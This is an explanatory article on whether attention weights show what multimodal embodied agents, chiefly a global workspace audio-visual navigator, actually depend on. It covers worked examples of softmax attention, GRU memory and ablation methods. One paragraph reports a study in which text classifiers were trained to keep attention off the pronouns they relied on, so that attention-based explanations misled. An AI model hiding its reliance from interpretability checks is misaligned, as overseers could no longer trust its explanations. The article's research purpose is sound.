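# Interpreting attention weights in multimodal embodied agents

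## Attention and recurrent memory in embodied agents

An embodied agent is a system that acts through a real or simulated body in response to sensor input, such as a humanoid robot or a program that steers a virtual body through a simulated house. Most such agents have several kinds of input, including camera images, sound, a written instruction, joint angles, and some trace of what happened earlier. Designers often combine these inputs through attention, a mechanism that gives each one a numerical weight at every moment, and researchers then interpret the weights as showing what the agent relies on. That interpretation is open to dispute for any neural network. Embodied agents add a complication, because an agent finding its way around a house must also carry information forward in time, often in a recurrent memory that has no attention weights of its own.

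### An agent that hears and sees

*SoundSpaces* (2019) introduced a simulator in which an agent sees and hears as it moves through realistic 3D buildings, along with a task called audio-visual navigation. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) describes the task as reaching a sounding object in an unknown, unmapped environment using only first-person sight and sound. In the original version, the object is a phone that rings continuously. At each time step, the agent receives one camera image and a two-channel recording, one channel per ear, and chooses a movement. Loudness helps because it varies with the length of the shortest path to the phone.

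A source is anything the agent can draw on at a time step. This navigator has vision and audio, and if it keeps a memory, that is a third source. *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2024) describes a later variant of the task in which the sound stops after a while. Memory matters more in this variant, because an agent that has not retained the sound's direction has to search without knowing which way to go.

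A source may reach the network as a single vector (a list of numbers) or as many. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process a sequence of vectors called tokens, each standing for a word piece, a small square of an image, a slice of sound or an action. Robot policies built on such models, known as vision-language-action models, put everything into one sequence. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the input of such a policy as a row of image-patch vectors followed by instruction-word vectors. Vision then enters as a few hundred tokens, each with its own attention weight, rather than as one item with a single weight.

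### Scaled dot-product attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the form of attention that most of these agents use. The network computes a query vector from whatever part of it is about to receive information, and it computes a key vector and a value vector from every source that could supply some. It compares the query with each key to get the weights, then adds up the values in proportion to the weights. When the query comes from one modality, say audio, and the keys and values from another, say vision, the term is cross-modal attention. In symbols:

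$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The capital letters are stacks of queries, keys and values, which let the network handle many queries at once. For a single query $q$ and sources numbered $i$, the formula comes down to

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

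where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on source $i$ and $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. The dot product $q\cdot k_i$ multiplies the two vectors component by component and sums the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes every weight positive and the whole set add up to 1.

Suppose the navigator's query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (2, 1, 1, 0) for vision, (0, 1, 0, 1) for audio and (1, −1, 1, −1) for memory. The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. The network divides them by √4 = 2 because each key has four components. The last column of the table adds a fourth option, the null input, discussed below.

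| Source | Query · key | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Weight with a null input added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.610 |
| Audio | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.225 |
| Memory | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | none | 0.083 |

If the value vectors are (1, 0) for vision, (0, 2) for audio and (3, 3) for memory, the output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (3, 3), or about (0.94, 0.76). Memory has the smallest weight but the longest value vector. Norm-based measures are designed to catch this kind of mismatch by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales.

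The attention weights depend on the division by √$d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it because dot products tend to grow with the number of components, and when scores are very large, training barely changes the softmax output. Without the division, the same query and keys would give vision a weight of 0.867 and memory 0.016. The ranking would be the same, but a chart of the weights would show attention much more concentrated on vision.

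### Weights as shares, and the null input

The weights of one query must sum to 1, so each is a share of a fixed total. Suppose the phone stops ringing and the audio score falls from 1 to −1, while the query and the other two keys stay the same. Vision's weight rises from 0.665 to 0.844 and memory's from 0.090 to 0.114. A graph over time would show memory's weight rising by about a quarter when the sound ended. That rise comes entirely from the drop in the audio score, so it is not evidence that the agent has begun to fall back on its memory.

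Subtracting 5 from all three scores in the table also leaves the weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The weights always sum to 100 per cent, so the network has no way to represent that nothing matches the query.

A null input is a remedy for this. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) appends a row of zeros to the inputs and computes a key and a value from it as from any other row. Since the formula only multiplies by matrices, the key is all zeros, which gives a score of exactly 0, and the value is all zeros, which adds nothing to the output. The weights now depend on how far the other scores are above or below 0. With the scores in the table, the null input makes little difference. But if 5 is subtracted from each of the three real scores, the null input gets 0.93 of the weight and the output shrinks almost to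 zero.

Goyal and colleagues built a network of many small modules, in which only the modules that put the least weight on the null are updated at each step. Mittal, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the design so that each module divides its attention between the current input, a higher layer's state from the previous step, and the null. Dossa and colleagues added a null to their global workspace agent, an audio-visual navigator, so that its central memory could be "inattentive". Image captioning has a similar need, since words like "of" and "a" have no counterpart in a picture, and *Knowing When to Look* (2016) introduced a captioning model with a similar fallback, a "visual sentinel". Even with a null input, the other weights are still only shares of whatever the null leaves over, and a trained agent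 may hardly use the null.

Each transformer layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 sets of weights for every token, so any single picture of "the attention" depends on whether the analyst chose one head, one layer or an average. To get a weight for a whole source, analysts usually add up the weights on its tokens, so the total depends partly on how many tokens the source has. If a policy has 256 image patches and 12 instruction words and spreads its attention evenly, the image patches get 96 per cent of the weight.

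### Recurrent memory and the gated recurrent unit

Attention over the current image and sound keeps nothing for later. For that, many agents use a recurrent memory, a vector that the network carries from one time step to the next and updates each time. The most common kind in these agents is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, devised for translating text. Writing $x_t$ for the new input and $h_{t-1}$ for the old memory, the update runs:

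$$r_t=\sigma(W_r x_t+U_r h_{t-1})$$
$$z_t=\sigma(W_z x_t+U_z h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde h_t=\tanh\!\big(W x_t+U(r_t\odot h_{t-1})\big)$$
$$h_t=z_t\odot h_{t-1}+(1-z_t)\odot\tilde h_t$$

The $W$ and $U$ matrices are learned, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The first two lines compute the gates. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old memory goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$, a proposal for the new memory. The update gate $z_t$ then sets the mixture of old memory and candidate. In Cho and colleagues' notation an update gate near 1 keeps the old memory, and one near 0 replaces it. (Some later authors write it the other way round, so it pays to check before interpreting a plot of gate values.)

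If one component of the memory has an old value of 0.8, a candidate of −0.2 and an update gate of 0.9, its new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.70. If the gate stays at 0.9 for ten steps, about 35 per cent of the original value remains, apart from anything the candidates carry over. With a gate of 0.99, about 90 per cent would remain, and with a gate of 0.5, about 0.1 per cent. Every component has its own gates, so one part of the vector can hold the direction of a phone that stopped ringing long ago while another part follows the latest camera frame.

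A GRU's reliance on the past is harder to read than an attention weight. A GRU with 64 memory components has 64 update gates and 64 reset gates at each step. A low update gate does not mean that the GRU has discarded the past, because the candidate state is partly computed from old memory whenever the reset gate is open. An agent can also use both mechanisms, with memory as one of its attention sources and a GRU elsewhere in the network. The attention weight on memory then reflects only the memory that passes through the attention step.

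### Why researchers read attention weights

Attention weights take little extra computation to obtain. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) points out that a language model already produces them when it generates text, whereas measuring the effect of inputs by removing them one at a time requires a new run of the model for each removal. Some fast implementations never store the weights, so the analyst has to recompute them. Needing less computation is a good reason to use attention weights when a robot must explain itself immediately.

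Attention weights are easy to visualize. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), an early captioning paper, enlarged a 14 × 14 grid of weights to match a 224 × 224 image, smoothed it and laid it over the photograph. In the paper's words, this added "an extra layer of interpretability". Robotics researchers still draw the same kind of heat map.

Attention weights look like measures of importance, which is partly why Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues (2024) chose attention in *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation*. Their humanoid robot iCub has to work out whom a speaker is addressing from the speaker's face and body pose. Concatenating the face and pose vectors would have been simplest, but it gives no way to extract their relative importance. Instead, the network scores each vector, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds the weighted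 vectors. The researchers read the two weights as the relative contributions of face and pose. They interpret weights over time in the same way. When the average weight in a sliding window of video frames exceeds an even share by a set margin, the system produces a sentence about whether the beginning, middle or end mattered most.

Dossa and colleagues explicitly assume that "the higher the attention weight, the greater the significance". More often, researchers leave this assumption unstated. Jain and Wallace (2019) observed in *Attention is not Explanation* that researchers often present the weights, at least implicitly, as the relative importance of the inputs. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found the same assumption behind many studies of language models.

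### Looking at a source and depending on it

That assumption combines two claims. The first, "the agent looked here", means that the source received a large weight at this step in this head, which can be read directly from the weights. The second, "the agent acted because of this", is about what would have happened otherwise. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence in this second sense, where an input influences a model if removing it would substantially change the model's output. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction for robot policies, between where a model focuses and whether those regions are causally necessary for the action.

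An attention weight may not reflect how much the agent's action depends on a source. If the ringing phone is in plain view, sight and sound both point to it, and the agent would act the same if it lost either one. The layers after the attention step may also make little use of its output. A source with a low weight may still affect the action through a route that bypasses attention. A weight of exactly zero does mean that the source contributed nothing through that head at that step, but a softmax doesn't produce exact zeros unless the source is masked.

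In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) use the established distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model. A heat map that highlights the phone is plausible. Kadem and Zheng still value such maps as a source of hypotheses, which seems right, but testing those hypotheses takes other tools, three of which recur in work on embodied agents.

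A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as which object made the sound, from a network's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information about that fact, but Zhang and colleagues stress that this does not show the agent uses that information.

Ablation means removing part of the network or its input, or replacing it with something uninformative, and measuring how the behaviour changes. An agent that was never trained on vectors of zeros may fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks the removed information, so many researchers substitute an average vector or a blurred image region.

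Attention knockout blocks chosen attention connections in a trained model and measures the effect on its output. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, do this by setting the connections' scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The softmax then redistributes the freed weight among the remaining sources. Knocking out audio in the worked example raises vision to 0.881 and memory to 0.119, so the output loses the sound and also draws more on vision and memory.

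A knockout also blocks only a particular connection at particular layers, so information from the source can still reach the target by other routes. For example, the instruction tokens may already have absorbed information from the image in earlier layers, and the action tokens can then get that information from the instruction tokens even when they can't attend to the image. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two interventions to test robot policies. One blocks attention between image and instruction tokens while the model is still processing its inputs, and the other blocks the action tokens from attending to the image or to the text.

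## An audio-visual navigator that attends to its current inputs

The global workspace agent that Dossa and colleagues published in June 2024 is a useful test case for interpreting attention weights. Its attention step has only four options (vision, audio, memory and a null input), and memory gets very little of the weight even though the task appears to require it. The design comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which specialized processes compete to put information into a small shared store that all of them can read. Accordingly, the agent chooses its actions from a central recurrent vector, the working memory, and a connection called global broadcast feeds the previous step's working memory back into the vision and audio encoders.

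### A sound that stops partway

Chen, Al-Halah and Grauman (2020) introduced the task in *Semantic Audio-Visual Navigation* and added it to the SoundSpaces simulator. The goal is one of 21 kinds of household object that makes a fitting sound, such as a toilet flushing, a fireplace crackling or food being chopped on a counter, rather than a phone ringing at an arbitrary spot. The agent is not given the goal's name or coordinates. It moves through a scan of a real building on a grid of points 1 m apart, and at each step it goes forward, turns left, turns right or stops. It succeeds only if it stops within 1 m of the object that made the sound, so stopping at another object of the same kind, such as a different chair, is a failure.

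The simulator draws the sound's length from a normal distribution with a mean of 15 seconds, a standard deviation of 9 seconds and a minimum of 5 seconds. Each step supplies one second of sound. An oracle that makes no mistakes needs about 26.5 actions on average in this grid version, according to *Semantic Audio-Visual Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). So on a typical route the sound stops a little after the halfway point, and in the hardest episodes the agent hears it for only five steps.

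Results from other agents suggest that memory helps in audio-visual navigation. Chen and colleagues compared the original SoundSpaces agent, which uses a GRU for memory, with a new agent that stores up to 150 past observations and keeps a running estimate of the goal's position and category. On sounds that were not in the training data, the GRU agent succeeded in 18.0 per cent of episodes and the new agent in 24.8 per cent. These figures include episodes in which the agent reached the goal after the sound had ended, which made up 6.9 per cent of all episodes for the GRU agent and 14.7 per cent for the new agent. Without them, the success rates are about the same, at 11.1 and 10.1 per cent, so the new agent's whole advantage came from episodes that finished after the sound had ended.

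Zeng and colleagues measured more directly how much losing the goal information hurts performance, in a successor task where the agent moves in steps of 0.25 m and turns of 15 degrees. They gave an agent a perfect readout of the goal's category, direction and distance. The agent succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time when the readout lasted until the end of the episode, and 41.4 per cent when it vanished along with the sound. Because a readout that updates itself is better than any memory, the 34-point gap is closer to an upper limit on the value of remembering than to an estimate of it.

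### The attention step

Dossa and colleagues' agent receives a 128 × 128 pixel colour image and a two-channel spectrogram, which shows how loud each pitch is over time. Chen and colleagues' agents also received a depth image and a reading of their own position. Without that reading, the first agent has to infer from sight and sound how far it has walked and turned.

Each modality has its own encoder, in which a convolutional network turns the image or spectrogram into a vector. A GRU then combines this vector with the encoder's previous state and, through global broadcast, with the previous working memory. Training was unstable until the researchers blocked the error signal from passing back through the broadcast connection.

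The attention step comes next. It has three queries, which come from the vision encoder, the audio encoder and the previous working memory. The keys and values come from the same three vectors, plus the null input. Writing $v_t$ and $a_t$ for the encoder outputs, $m_{t-1}$ for the previous working memory and $V$ for the matrix that computes the values, the result for each query $s$ is

$$\tilde s_t=\alpha_{s,v}\,Vv_t+\alpha_{s,a}\,Va_t+\alpha_{s,m}\,Vm_{t-1}+\alpha_{s,0}\cdot 0,\qquad s\in\{v,a,m\}$$

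and the central GRU then computes the new working memory:

$$m_t=\mathrm{GRU}\big(\text{input}=[\tilde v_t,\tilde a_t],\ \text{old memory}=\tilde m_t\big)$$

Each step therefore produces twelve weights, four for each query. If the weights were even, each would be 0.25. The results for the vision and audio queries are the central GRU's new input, and the result for the working-memory query replaces the GRU's old memory. A small policy network then picks the action from $m_t$.

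In this step, working memory serves as both a query and a key-value pair. As a query, it helps determine how much vision and audio pass through. As a key-value pair, it provides content that the agent can copy forward in time, and the attention weight on memory measures only this copying.

### Learning from an oracle

Dossa and colleagues trained the agent by behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning on an expert's decisions. The expert, an oracle built into SoundSpaces, supplied 500,000 steps, each pairing an observation with the oracle's action. The researchers chose cloning over reinforcement learning partly because an agent that learns by trial and error affects which situations it sees. With cloning, every agent saw the same data, so differences between agents are easier to trace to their design.

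They trained agents with working memories of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 components. For each size they ran five seeds, which are training runs that differ only in their random numbers. Each run took about five days on one graphics card. Each encoder outputs 64 components, so the smallest working memory is half the size of one encoder's output. The largest is four times the size of both outputs together, so it is hardly a bottleneck.

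The baseline agent has the same recurrent encoders and central GRU, but no global broadcast or attention step. Because it lacks both, a gap in success between the two agents can't show which component is responsible.

The global workspace agent succeeded in about 80 per cent of episodes at every memory size except 256. The baseline succeeded in somewhat above 60 per cent at small sizes and caught up as the memory grew. Both rates are far above the roughly 25 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported for their best agent, but the comparison is loose. Chen and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning and tested on 1,000 episodes in buildings that were not in the training data, while the 80 per cent figure is a rolling score over each run's latest 50 evaluation episodes.

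Some of the runs at size 256 did badly. Dossa and colleagues suggest that these are outliers, which is possible, but they summarized the runs with an interquartile mean, which leaves out the extremes, so a single bad run in five would barely have moved it. Another possible cause is the learning rate. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each size, using ten trial runs half as long as the final ones. The learning rate selected for size 256 was 0.0045, the highest of all ten configurations and more than twice that of any other global workspace agent. A rate that works for half a run may be too high for a full one. The researchers suspect that the short trials caused the drops in performance that some agents show after the halfway point.

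They conclude from the flat scores that the task needs little memory capacity, which is different from needing no memory. Five yes-or-no answers can identify one of 21 categories, and a rough direction takes only a few more. An agent could depend completely on remembering the category and direction and still do as well with 32 components as with 512.

### Where the weights go

Dossa and colleagues averaged the attention weights for each memory size over 150 evaluation trajectories and all five seeds. The table shows the results.

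| Query from | Keys with most of the weight | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Audio | New input to the central GRU |
| Audio | Vision | New input to the central GRU |
| Previous working memory | Vision, audio or both | Old memory of the central GRU |

All the queries give little weight to the memory and null keys. The researchers correctly describe the first two rows as cross-attention between the input modalities, but this does not necessarily mean that the agent blends sight and sound. Suppose the audio query gave all its weight to vision and the vision query gave all its weight to audio. By the formula above, the central GRU would receive a pure vision vector in the audio position and a pure audio vector in the vision position. It could learn to use them as easily as if they had not been swapped.

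The third row matters for memory because, if the working-memory query gives almost no weight to the memory key, the vector that replaces the GRU's old memory consists almost entirely of encoder outputs. If the weight on the memory key is 0.05 at every step, then, ignoring differences in vector length, about a twentieth of the old memory passes through each attention step, and about one part in 8,000 remains after three steps. Information about a direction heard before the sound stopped could not last through ten silent steps by this route.

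The averages hide large differences between agents. Dossa and colleagues plotted the working-memory query's weights step by step, over five trajectories for each seed, and found no consistent pattern among agents with the same memory size. Memory size itself had a clear effect. In agents with a small working memory, the weights mixed the modalities and shifted during the episode. As memory size increased, the weights changed less and became more binary, with nearly all the weight on one key. In agents with the largest memories, they settled at the start of an episode and mostly stayed there. The vision and audio queries followed similar trends.

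The researchers' explanation is that a tight bottleneck forces an agent to choose what to let in at each moment, while an agent with spare room doesn't have to. But the agents were tuned separately for each memory size, so they also differ in learning rate and other settings. Those settings vary irregularly from one size to the next, while the weights harden steadily, so tuning alone probably isn't the cause.

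### What one seed's map shows

Five networks with the same design, data and settings learned to attend in different ways and performed about equally well, except at size 256. A heat map from one of them therefore describes that network, but doesn't establish that the task calls for attending to audio or that the architecture favours vision, because a network trained from another seed may show the reverse.

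Averaging attention weights over seeds can hide differences between agents. If three of five agents give all of the working-memory query's weight to vision and the other two give it all to audio, the average is 0.6 for vision and 0.4 for audio. That looks like an agent that blends the two, although none of the five does. When the published averages show the working-memory query matched with both modalities, this could mean blending, disagreement between seeds, or both. The averages at size 256 also include failed runs, so they partly describe agents that could not do the task.

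The disagreement between seeds may mean that the agents found different strategies, each relying on the sources it weights most heavily, or that the weights have little effect on what the agents do. The second is a real possibility in this design because vision and audio can both reach the central GRU through the results of the other two queries, whichever source the working-memory query weights more heavily. Success rates cannot distinguish between these interpretations, since two agents that both score 80 per cent may fail in different episodes and take different routes in the ones they complete.

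Later work has mostly cited this agent without re-examining it. *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper with no experiments, cites it in support of the benefits of broadcast. *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different mechanism for selecting modalities and describes attention in such models as "understudied".

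The most relevant follow-up is *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026), which lists the navigator among workspace models that researchers have judged by performance and ablation. He and Wu argue that such evaluations "show that a workspace helps and leave open how it is used". Their experiments use small networks that answer questions about text. One module has information on who holds each object, another has information on where each person is, and the two communicate through a shared workspace. To answer where the football is, for example, the network needs both the fact that Jeff holds it and the fact that Jeff is in the room.

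He and Wu test what the receiving module does with a message by replacing it with one from a different input, in which Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. In the original input, Bill is in the hospital. The receiver answers "room" if it ignores the new message, "kitchen" if it only passes on an answer that the sender has already worked out, and "hospital" if it looks Bill up in its own records. Two models that differed only in their training data each answered at least 511 of 512 ordinary questions correctly. After the swap, one gave the passed-on answer in 511 of 512 cases and the other gave the looked-up answer in all 512. Models with another of their designs, in which a single module could read all the records, hardly used the broadcast and still answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions correctly when it was set to zero.

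None of these networks navigates a building, so the numbers don't measure the navigator's behavior. But they make it more plausible that agents with equal scores can use a workspace in different ways, or barely use it. The same kind of swap would work on the navigator. A researcher could take the working memory from an episode with a sink to the left, insert it just after the sound stops in an episode with a chair to the right, and watch which way the agent turns.

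### The inference to current inputs

Dossa and colleagues write that the low average weights on the memory and null keys potentially imply that "most of the important information lies with the current inputs". This follows if a larger weight means a more important source, as they assume, and if the vision and audio keys represent the current inputs.

The task gives the idea some support. An agent that is facing the right way when the sound stops can keep walking, and by then the object may be in view. The researchers similarly suggest that in some episodes the agent may be able to finish by sight alone. The oracle's demonstrations may encourage this, since an agent that has followed a good route so far is often heading towards the goal.

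Averaging over time weakens the inference, though. In a 27-step episode, an agent might give memory a weight of 0.9 for the two steps after the sound ends and zero otherwise. Its average weight on memory would be 0.07, far below an even share of 0.25, so memory would look almost unused in a chart of averages. Yet those two steps might determine which door the agent goes through. The published averages do not separate steps with sound from steps without it, the distinction that matters most in this task. They also come from a narrow sample, as the 150 trajectories cover only six of the 21 object categories and five scenes, compared with 56 scenes in the training data.

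Vision queries give most of their weight to audio, and in the largest agents the weights barely change after the start of the episode. These agents therefore keep attending to audio long after the sound has stopped, when the spectrogram no longer contains any trace of the goal. If the audio vector is still useful at that point, the useful information can't come from the current second of sound, but it could come from the recurrent encoder's other inputs, which are its own previous state and the previous working memory. Dossa and colleagues note that past information can reach the encoders through the global broadcast, and when they compared the size of the encoders' input weights, those for the previous working memory were larger than those for the new image and sound.

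## How the same navigator can still depend on the past

The vision and audio vectors that the navigator attends to can carry information from the past, because the GRU that produces each one also takes in its own previous state and the previous working memory. The agent can therefore give nearly all its attention weight to vision and audio while acting mostly on information from earlier steps. Dossa and colleagues conclude that their agents use the broadcast this way. The design allows it, but it is harder to establish whether the trained agents do it and how far back the information they use goes.

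### Four routes from memory to action

Suppose a chair scrapes for five steps and then goes quiet, and at step 12 the agent stands in a corridor with two doors. The spectrogram no longer contains the chair's sound, so any information the agent still has from the scraping must have come through a recurrent vector. That information can reach the choice of door in four ways.

The agent can attend to its working memory, which supplies one of the keys. If that key gets a weight of 0.4, the output includes 0.4 times the memory's value vector. Only this way of depending on the past appears as weight on memory in a chart of attention weights.

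Memory can also steer attention, because the previous working memory is one of the three queries. It can shift the balance between sight and sound even if the memory key gets no weight. But a query can pass on little information this way, because its four weights sum to 1 and so it controls at most three independent numbers in each attention head. A detail such as the chair having been on the left has to be in one of the vectors the agent attends to. In the agents with the largest working memories, the weights hardly change after the start of an episode, so the query passes on almost nothing new.

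Memory can enter the sensory encoders, before the attention step. Writing $x^v_t$ and $x^a_t$ for what the convolutional networks extract from the new image and spectrogram, the two encoders compute

$$v_t=\mathrm{GRU}_v\big(\text{input}=[x^v_t,\,m_{t-1}],\ \text{old state}=v_{t-1}\big)$$
$$a_t=\mathrm{GRU}_a\big(\text{input}=[x^a_t,\,m_{t-1}],\ \text{old state}=a_{t-1}\big)$$

Each line combines one new input with two old ones. If the audio encoder's update gates stay close to 1 (in the notation where 1 keeps the old state), $a_{12}$ is close to $a_5$, the state from when the chair last scraped. A chart labels the weight on this vector "audio", although it is mostly a memory of earlier audio. Because both encoders read the same working memory, the vision vector can also contain information about something the agent heard.

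Finally, the recurrent cell after the attention step can carry memory forward through its own gates. This is the main route in the baseline agent, whose central GRU keeps its previous state unaltered. In the global workspace agent, the old memory entering this cell is mostly a blend of vision and audio vectors, so the cell carries information about the past only if the encoders have already put it in those vectors.

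If the memory key gets almost no weight at every step, anything the agent retains for more than a step or two must pass through the encoders. This conclusion does not require measuring the encoders, but it holds only if the weight stays low throughout the episode, which an average over episodes cannot establish.

An encoder can receive past information through its own earlier states or through the broadcast from working memory. The error from a wrong turn at step 12 can flow back through the audio encoder's earlier states, so training can teach that encoder to hold a direction for many steps. Dossa and colleagues blocked the error signal on the broadcast connection. An encoder could still learn to read the working memory, but the error from its later mistakes could not flow back along that connection to change what the working memory had stored. The encoders' own states are therefore more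 likely to be the long-term store, though nobody has measured this.

Language researchers found a similar problem in recurrent text classifiers. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used biographies whose labels, male or female, depended only on the pronouns in the text, and trained classifiers with a penalty for attending to those pronouns. In a recurrent classifier that read the text in both directions, the share of attention on the pronouns fell from 96.8 per cent to practically zero, while accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. When the researchers set the remaining pronoun weights to exactly zero, this classifier still got more than 99 per cent right. The same change reduced the accuracy of a simpler classifier, which attended directly to the words with no recurrent layer, to about 50 per cent, or chance.

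The recurrent layer had copied information from the pronouns into the vectors of neighbouring words before the model computed attention. The navigator's encoders can do the same across time steps. But Pruthi and colleagues trained their classifiers to keep attention off the pronouns, and nobody trained the navigator to hide its use of memory. The experiment therefore shows how much attention weights can differ from what a model depends on, but not how often this happens.

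### A worked mixture

A small calculation shows how the two readings fit together. Suppose the agent puts 0.70 of its weight on vision, 0.25 on audio and 0.05 on memory, where "memory" means anything from before the current step. Suppose also that the vision vector is 30 per cent new image and 70 per cent memory, and that the audio vector is 40 per cent new sound and 60 per cent memory.

| Source attended to | Weight | New input in the source | Memory in the source | New input in the output | Memory in the output |
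|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.70 | 30% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Audio | 0.25 | 40% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Memory | 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The agent gives 95 per cent of its attention to "current" sources, yet 69 per cent of the output comes from memory. In general, if $w$ stands for the weights and $s$ for the share of memory within each sensory vector,

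$$\text{memory in the output}=w_m+w_v s_v+w_a s_a$$

Memory would supply 5 per cent of the output if both sensory vectors were entirely new, and 100 per cent if both were entirely old. The weight on the memory key therefore gives only a lower limit on memory's share. The actual share also depends on how much of each sensory vector is old, which the attention weights don't measure.

If a sound has stopped and each output of the mixture becomes the next step's memory, almost none of the original content would survive three steps through the memory key alone. With a memory share of 0.69, about a third survives. Only 2.4 per cent remains after ten steps, so even an agent that takes most of each output from memory may forget the sound's direction quickly. To keep half of the original content for ten steps, it would need a memory share of about 0.93 per step. The same attention weights allow that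 share if the vision and audio vectors are about 93 per cent memory on average.

Attention rollout, a method for transformers, also multiplies shares along each path and adds up the paths. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* because tokens in the higher layers already contain information from many other tokens. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed when they blanked out each one. In the last layer, the raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with that ranking, and the rollout weights had 0.71. Rollout helped much less on a larger pretrained model that judged the sentiment of film reviews. There, the last-layer correlation with input gradients, another estimate of each word's importance, rose only from 0.09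 to 0.13.

Rollout calculates its shares from the attention weights in the lower layers, assuming that half of each vector is copied from the same token's vector in the layer below. In the navigator, the layer below attention is a GRU, which has no attention weights to multiply. The 70 and 60 per cent in the example are therefore invented, and the navigator's attention maps can't provide the real values.

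A GRU's output may not split into definite shares for the new image and the past, because a GRU multiplies as well as adds. Suppose the new image sets a gate to 0.5, and the gate scales a remembered value of 4 to 2. Setting either the gate or the remembered value to zero removes the whole 2, so by that test each is responsible for all of it. The example also assumes that the vectors have similar lengths and don't cancel out, the problem that weight-times-norm analysis addresses.

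### The size of the encoders' input weights

Dossa and colleagues looked for the missing shares in the encoders' learned weights. Each encoder GRU has a linear layer that multiplies every incoming number by a weight and adds up the results. They split these weights into those that act on the new image or sound and those that act on the previous working memory, averaged the size of the weights in each group, and normalized the averages by the size of the inputs. By this measure, the previous working memory had more weight than the new input in both encoders. They concluded that the agents "are in fact using the global broadcast to propagate information over time".

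How much a source adds to a sum depends on the size of its weights times the size of its inputs. A weight of 0.1 on a value of 2 adds more than a weight of 0.15 on a value of 0.5. The paper's description, "normalized by the average magnitude of the input features", would ordinarily mean division. But the stated purpose is to allow for sensory features and working memory having different distributions, and for a measure of contribution that calls for multiplication. Division would make a source look less important the larger its values are. With the numbers just given, the choice reverses the ranking:

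| Input to the encoder | Average weight | Average input | Weight × input | Weight ÷ input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous working memory | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| New image | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.30 |

If the researchers multiplied, they measured roughly the right thing. If they divided, their ranking still holds wherever the working memory's values are at least as large as the sensory features'. A source that ranks first after division by the larger values must have larger weights, so it would also rank first after multiplication. Where the working memory's values are smaller, the ranking could be wrong. The paper's text does not give the input sizes, but the researchers published their code, and the normalization line would show which calculation they used.

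Even the right product would leave out a lot, because an average doesn't reflect how many numbers each source supplies. If an encoder reads all 512 components of the largest working memory alongside 64 image features, the memory adds eight times as many terms to the sum, even if both sources have the same average weight and input size.

The average also leaves out direction. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the weighted inputs cancel when the two inputs are equal and add up to 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, but the average sizes are the same in both cases.

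The product also leaves out variation over time. Suppose the working memory value in the table is 2.0 at every step. Its contribution is then always 0.20, so it gives the encoder no information and a fixed constant could replace it. Suppose also that the image feature varies between 0 and 1, with its average still 0.5. Its contribution then varies between 0 and 0.15. Ranking by the product puts the working memory first, although only the image can change what the agent does.

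The gates also make the weights harder to interpret. Input to a GRU goes into the reset gate, the update gate and the candidate state, and a large weight has a different effect in each. If the update gate for a component is 0.99, the candidate contributes only a hundredth of that component's new state, however large its weights are. The working memory might also matter mainly through the gates, for example by making the audio encoder keep its state once the sound stops. It would then strongly affect what the encoder remembers without supplying any of the content.

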